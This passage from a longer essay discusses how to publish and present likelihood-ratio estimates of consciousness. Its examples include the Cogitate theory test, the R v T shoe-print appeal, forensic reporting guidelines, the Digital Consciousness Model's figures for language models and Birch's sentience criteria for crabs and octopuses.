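Some likelihoods can be checked, because a theory of consciousness can predict the result of a brain experiment. In 2023 Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed that rival theorists test their theories this way, in Bayesian terms. The theorists would state models in advance, score each on how well it predicted the data, and add up the evidence over many studies, rather than look for one experiment that refutes a theory.

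Scoring of this kind penalises overconfidence. Suppose one theorist gives each of four predicted results a probability of 0.95, and another gives each of them 0.7. If three of the four occur, the first theorist assigned that outcome a probability of 0.95³ × 0.05, or 0.043, and the second assigned it 0.7³ × 0.3, or 0.103. The evidence favours the second theorist by 2.4 to 1, although both got three predictions right.

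Predicting in advance also prevents after-the-fact interpretation, which is common in consciousness research. In 2022 Itay Yaron and colleagues reviewed 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted in light of four leading theories. Most of the interpretations came after the results, and the reviewers could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone. A study that would have supported the same theory whatever its results has a likelihood ratio of 1.

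The largest test of advance predictions so far compared global neuronal workspace theory with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how unified a system's causal structure is. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and the Cogitate Consortium then scanned 256 people. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly missing. Heffernan's *Our Consciousness Is Linked to Our Humanity, and AI Should Extend It* quotes the conclusion that the results matched some predictions of each theory while "substantially challenging key tenets of both theories".

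Turning that into a likelihood ratio requires the probability of each result under each theory, which a yes-or-no prediction doesn't provide. A theory's supporters can also blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption, such as that the scanner was sensitive enough to detect the synchrony. Stating probabilities beforehand forces them to account for such excuses. If a theorist thinks there is a 30% chance that the scanner will miss the effect, she can't give a 95% probability to detecting it.

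A good record of predictions would give people a reason to change the weights they assign to theories, which now come mostly from opinion. It would help less in judging machines, because experiments on human brains can't show whether a workspace is enough for consciousness or produces it only in living tissue.

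## What to publish so that others can check and redo the estimate

Other people can check a judge's numbers for contradictions, or compare them with counts, only if she publishes them. A good test of what she publishes is whether a stranger who rejects one of her numbers can find it, replace it with his own and see the new result. A final probability alone fails this test, and so does a word such as "moderate", as an English murder case showed.

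### The shoe print in R v T

Part of the evidence against T, the defendant, was a shoe print that could have come from his trainers. The prosecution's expert reported a "moderate" degree of scientific support for the view that it did. He had reached that word through a calculation in his notes, which he didn't explain in his report or to the jury:

| Feature of the print | Share of other shoes that would match | Ratio |
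|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | 20% | 5 |
| Size | 10% | 10 |
| Wear | 50% | 2 |
| Damage | Nearly all | 1 |
| All four | 1% | 100 |

The 20% came from shoes that forensic laboratories had received in other cases. National sales figures would have made the pattern look much rarer and the ratio much larger. Because the defence had seen only the word, it could hardly argue about which shoes to count.

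The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2010. The judges said that experts must set out how they reached their conclusions. They accepted calculating likelihood ratios by formula for DNA but not for shoe prints, because nobody has reliable figures for how common each kind of shoe is. The next year, a large group of forensic scientists and statisticians objected in a position statement, arguing that a likelihood ratio is a way of reasoning about evidence and that an expert can use one without a database.

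The judges were right about disclosure. Their other rule would forbid any likelihood ratio for consciousness, where the data are far thinner than for shoes, but experts would still have to judge how strong the evidence is. An expert who reports only "moderate support" still assumes that some fraction of other shoes would match the print, and readers can't check that fraction if he doesn't state it.

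The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, an association of forensic laboratories, endorsed ratios in a 2015 guideline. It tells experts to state at least two competing hypotheses and to report how probable the findings are under each, not how probable the hypotheses are. They should use measured data where they can, and justify any number that rests on experience. If nobody can formulate an alternative hypothesis, they shouldn't report the strength of the evidence at all. They may report a word instead of a number, but they must choose the number first and then the word that goes with it. (In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization added its own standards on forensic interpretation and reporting.)

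### A record for one ratio

The judge of the invented animal could follow these rules by keeping a one-page record for each finding. For the trade-off between shock and shelter, it might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Entry | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| System and hypotheses | Adults of one shore species. C: they have felt experience. Not-C: they don't, but they have the same body plan, nervous system and way of life |
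| Evidence | 60 animals, one laboratory. They left a poor shelter at a median of 4 volts and a good one at 7 |
| Source | The published article, its results table and the raw data |
| Rival explanations | Touching a good shelter suppresses escape by reflex. Or a good shelter fits tightly, so leaving it takes longer |
| P(E given C) | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.8). A conscious animal should weigh pain against safety, but these shocks may have been too weak or too strong to show it |
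| P(E given not-C) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3). There is a 25% chance that a rival explanation applies, and then a 65% chance of this result. Otherwise the chance is 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 (1.3 to 8) |
| Judge and date | A biologist, working alone, March 2026 |
| Knew the result beforehand | Yes |
| Links to other findings | Judged as if it were the only one. Assumed independent of wound-tending |
| What would change the numbers | Finding the same behaviour in animals with disconnected brains would raise P(E given not-C). Repeating the result with equally tight shelters would lower it |

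A reader who thinks such reflexes are common can now change one figure, raising the 25% to 50%. The false positive rate becomes 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.7. The ratios for the judge's other three findings multiply to 1 after allowing for overlap, so his combined ratio is also 1.7. With her prior of 0.20, he gets a 30% probability that the animal is conscious, where she got 43%. He can also see that his false positive rate of 0.35 is outside the range she gave.

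The entry on links matters most for the anaesthetic finding, because a reader who didn't know that this finding overlaps with wound-tending would calculate a total ratio of 6 instead of 3.

Reasons take the longest to write, but critics need them most. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on risks to food, animals and plants, handles this well. When its plant health experts estimate how often imported plants will carry a pest, they write separate reasons for their low, middle and high values, and for how confident they are that the true value is near the middle one. A judge who did this for the trade-off would have to explain why she ruled out a false positive rate of 0.05, and a critic could then dispute her explanation.

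The Authority's 2018 guidance on uncertainty also asks assessors to list any doubts that their numbers leave out. The judge's list would include the possibility that there are kinds of non-conscious animal nobody has thought of. Under the guidance, assessors who can't narrow a probability to less than the full range from 0 to 100% should report that the answer is unknown.

### What the two models disclose

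Shiller and colleagues publish the code for the Digital Consciousness Model, the recipe that turns grades into probabilities, and the wording of all 206 survey questions. Publishing the recipe has already been useful, because readers can learn only from it that "support" behaves as an odds ratio.

They also print every rating that the 13 experts gave to the stances, with each expert identified by letter, and disclose that they approached around 30 people. One expert gave the biological analogy stance 9 out of 10 and the computational analogy stance 0, while another gave them 0 and 10. A reader who agrees with either expert can use that expert's weights instead of the average.

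The results for each stance are harder to use because Shiller and colleagues show most of them only in charts. In three places, they name the two stances that count most heavily against language models. Biological analogy is always one of them, but the other is given first as computational analogy, then as field mechanisms, and then as embodied agency. A table of results for all 13 stances and four systems would show which is correct.

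It is also unclear which models count as "2024 LLMs", one of the systems in the survey. The category excludes more recent reasoning models, but its examples include Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in 2025. Someone repeating the survey wouldn't know whether to ask about that model.

The biggest gap is in the reasons. The stances have 69 links to features, each with one grade for support and one for demandingness. Shiller and colleagues describe each stance in a paragraph or two, but they don't give a reason for each grade or say which source it came from. The demandingness grades for one feature, complexity, show why this matters:

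| Stance | Demandingness of complexity | Implied share of non-conscious systems that are complex |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | Overwhelmingly demanding | 2% |
| Integrated information | Moderately demanding | 25% |
| Global workspace | Weakly undemanding | 60% |
| Biological and computational analogy | Moderately undemanding | 75% |
| Both recurrent processing stances | Strongly undemanding | 89% |

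Some of this variation makes sense, because if complexity makes systems conscious, few non-conscious systems will be complex. But 89% can be right only for a fairly sophisticated group of non-conscious systems, and readers can't tell which group the team had in mind. Demandingness can also stand for how much of a feature a stance requires, so the 2% may refer to a higher degree of complexity than the 89% does. Yet the model uses the same indicators of complexity, with the same strengths, for every stance.

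The 2% is important because language models got their highest score, 0.57, on the cognitive complexity stance. If a critic replaced the 2% with the 25% from the integrated information stance and kept the support grade, the recipe would give a ratio for complexity of just under 4 instead of 45. If the team explained the 2% in one sentence, the critic could see whether he disagreed with them about the systems, the threshold or the number.

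Shiller and colleagues explain one pair of grades in their main text. On the attention schema stance, they call selective attention "only weakly demanding" because some systems have attention without a model of their own attention. Their appendix, however, grades the same link as neutral. The difference is small (a ratio of 2.1 or 1.8), but readers can't tell which grade the team intended. Five stances also rely on a feature, "coherence", that is missing from the list of feature definitions.

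The five-level model does better for readers who don't program, because Chandaria and colleagues provide an interactive tool in which anyone can choose which indicators a system has and switch between the strict and looser chains. Readers who want different likelihoods have to use the code, which also documents how the older model's grades were turned into probabilities. Neither paper gives the reasons for those grades, so a critic can't learn from them why a self-model counts for as much as it does.

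Anyone who moves numbers between models should also check the units. Shiller and colleagues express "strongly demanding" as odds of 8 and warn that some people who reuse their labels write it as a false positive rate, which would be 0.11. The two figures mean the same thing, but a program that expects one will give wrong results if someone enters the other.

### Presenting the result

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. The figure depends heavily on their illustrative prior of 1/6. In *Digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, they also tell readers who aren't confident in the priors not to be confident in the final probabilities.

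The warning is sound, but people will probably remember the 8% better than the warning. It is safer to give the ratio for each theory first, and then a table of what it does to several priors. For 2024 language models, two of the 13 stances would look like this:

| Prior | Biological analogy (ratio about 0.1) | Cognitive complexity (ratio about 6.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1/6 | 2% | 57% |
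| 50% | 9% | 87% |
| 90% | 47% | 98% |

Readers can find the row and column closest to their own view and see that neither stance gives 8% from a prior of 1/6. An average can follow the table, with its weights and prior stated.

The table should use the same prior for every system. Shiller and colleagues mostly do this, but in one chart they use priors of 10% for language models and ELIZA and 90% for chickens and humans, to show that the model allows different priors. Those priors alone make the odds for chickens 81 times the odds for language models. The published likelihood ratios, 4.6 for chickens and 0.43 for language models, add a further factor of only about 11. Someone who saw only this chart could easily think the evidence produced a gap that comes mostly from the priors.

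A summary should give only as many digits as the judge's knowledge supports. The published ratio for humans is 28.33, but it comes from a posterior rounded to 0.85, and any posterior that rounds to 0.85 gives a ratio between 27.3 and 29.5. "About 30" would be enough. For the invented animal, the calculation gives 43% with a range of 23% to 73%, so a summary could say "about 40%, but it could be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters". The exact figures belong in the spreadsheet, where readers need them to check that they have reproduced the calculation.

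A report that describes a likelihood ratio in words should give the number beside them. Shiller and colleagues call the evidence for consciousness "strong" for chickens, with a ratio of 4.6, and "very strong" for humans, with a ratio of 28. On the example scale in the European forensic guideline, those ratios are "weak support" and "moderate support", and "very strong" starts at 10,000. Neither scale is wrong, but a reader who knew one and saw only the other's words would be badly misled.

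### Do numbers claim too much?

Many people dislike putting numbers on consciousness. A ratio of 0.43 based on 206 indicators and hundreds of computer runs looks like a measurement, even to someone who has read that it isn't one. The judge may also have had no number in mind until somebody asked for one.

The usual reply is that describing a likelihood in words involves the same judgements but hides them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, recalled that in 1951 his analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

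There is also some evidence that numbers carry information that words lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded a large set of numerical forecasts about world politics to the few categories that verbal scales allow. The forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But those forecasts could be checked against what happened, and nobody can do that with likelihood ratios for consciousness.

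The objection seems right about how people read numbers, but that doesn't seem a good reason to withhold them. Rounding and giving ranges avoid unjustified digits. It is harder to keep the numbers from looking like measurements, especially when the model is large. It helps to print the word "judged" beside each ratio, and to put the guesses that matter most next to the result rather than in an appendix. For the invented animal, the headline result could be given as about 40% if one in five non-conscious animals would make the trade-off, and about 30% if one in three would.

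### Grading the criteria instead

The British government used a different method when it had to decide whether its new animal sentience law should cover crabs and octopuses. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and four colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for it at the London School of Economics. They used eight criteria, the same ones that Dawkins later said simple machines could meet:

- pain receptors
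- brain regions that combine information
- nerve connections between the two
- responses that anaesthetics or painkillers change
- trade-offs between harm and reward
- flexible protection of wounds
- learning to avoid harm
- seeking painkillers when injured

For each group of animals, the reviewers stated how confident they were that it met each criterion, then counted the criteria for which their confidence was high or very high. They called three such criteria "substantial" evidence of sentience, five "strong" and seven "very strong". On this scale, the evidence was very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. The government added the wider groups these animals belong to, cephalopods and decapods, to what became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

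This method does very well on part of the stranger's test. A critic can look up any criterion, read the studies behind it and change the grade. Nobody has to supply a prior or imagine a non-conscious crab. The reviewers explained that low confidence meant weak or missing research, not evidence that the animal lacked sentience.

But counting criteria relies on unstated judgements about likelihood ratios. It treats the criteria as equally important and ignores overlap between them. An animal with nerve connections between its pain receptors and its integrating brain regions must have both, so meeting the third criterion guarantees the first two and is enough for "substantial" evidence without any behavioural evidence. The invented animal would also meet three criteria, through wound-tending, the trade-off and the anaesthetic finding, although the anaesthetic finding adds nothing to the wound-tending.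 Its failure to learn across a time gap wouldn't count against it.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes a category that needs no probability either. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to work out what might harm the system and how to prevent it. Citizens' panels would then discuss which precautions are proportionate. The invented animal would probably qualify whether its total ratio was 1.2 or 11, so a regulator using this category could act before the judges agreed on the ratio.

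Graded criteria work better when the decision is simple and has a low threshold, and when the false positive rates are so uncertain that the ratio could be almost anything above 1. They also suit officials who must defend a decision in public, because "it meets five of eight criteria" is easy to explain and check. Ratios work better when findings conflict or overlap, or when a decision depends on how probable consciousness is, not just on whether it is a realistic possibility.

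Ratios are also better for comparing very different systems, because a plain count cannot record how often a non-conscious chatbot would meet the behavioural criteria. Birch has to deal with this separately by warning that language models can mimic the behaviour people use as a marker of sentience.

A judge can also use both. The London grades express confidence that an animal *has* an indicator, while a likelihood ratio expresses how strongly having it would count for or against consciousness. The record for the trade-off could list "medium confidence, one laboratory" beside the evidence and leave the ratio of 3 unchanged.
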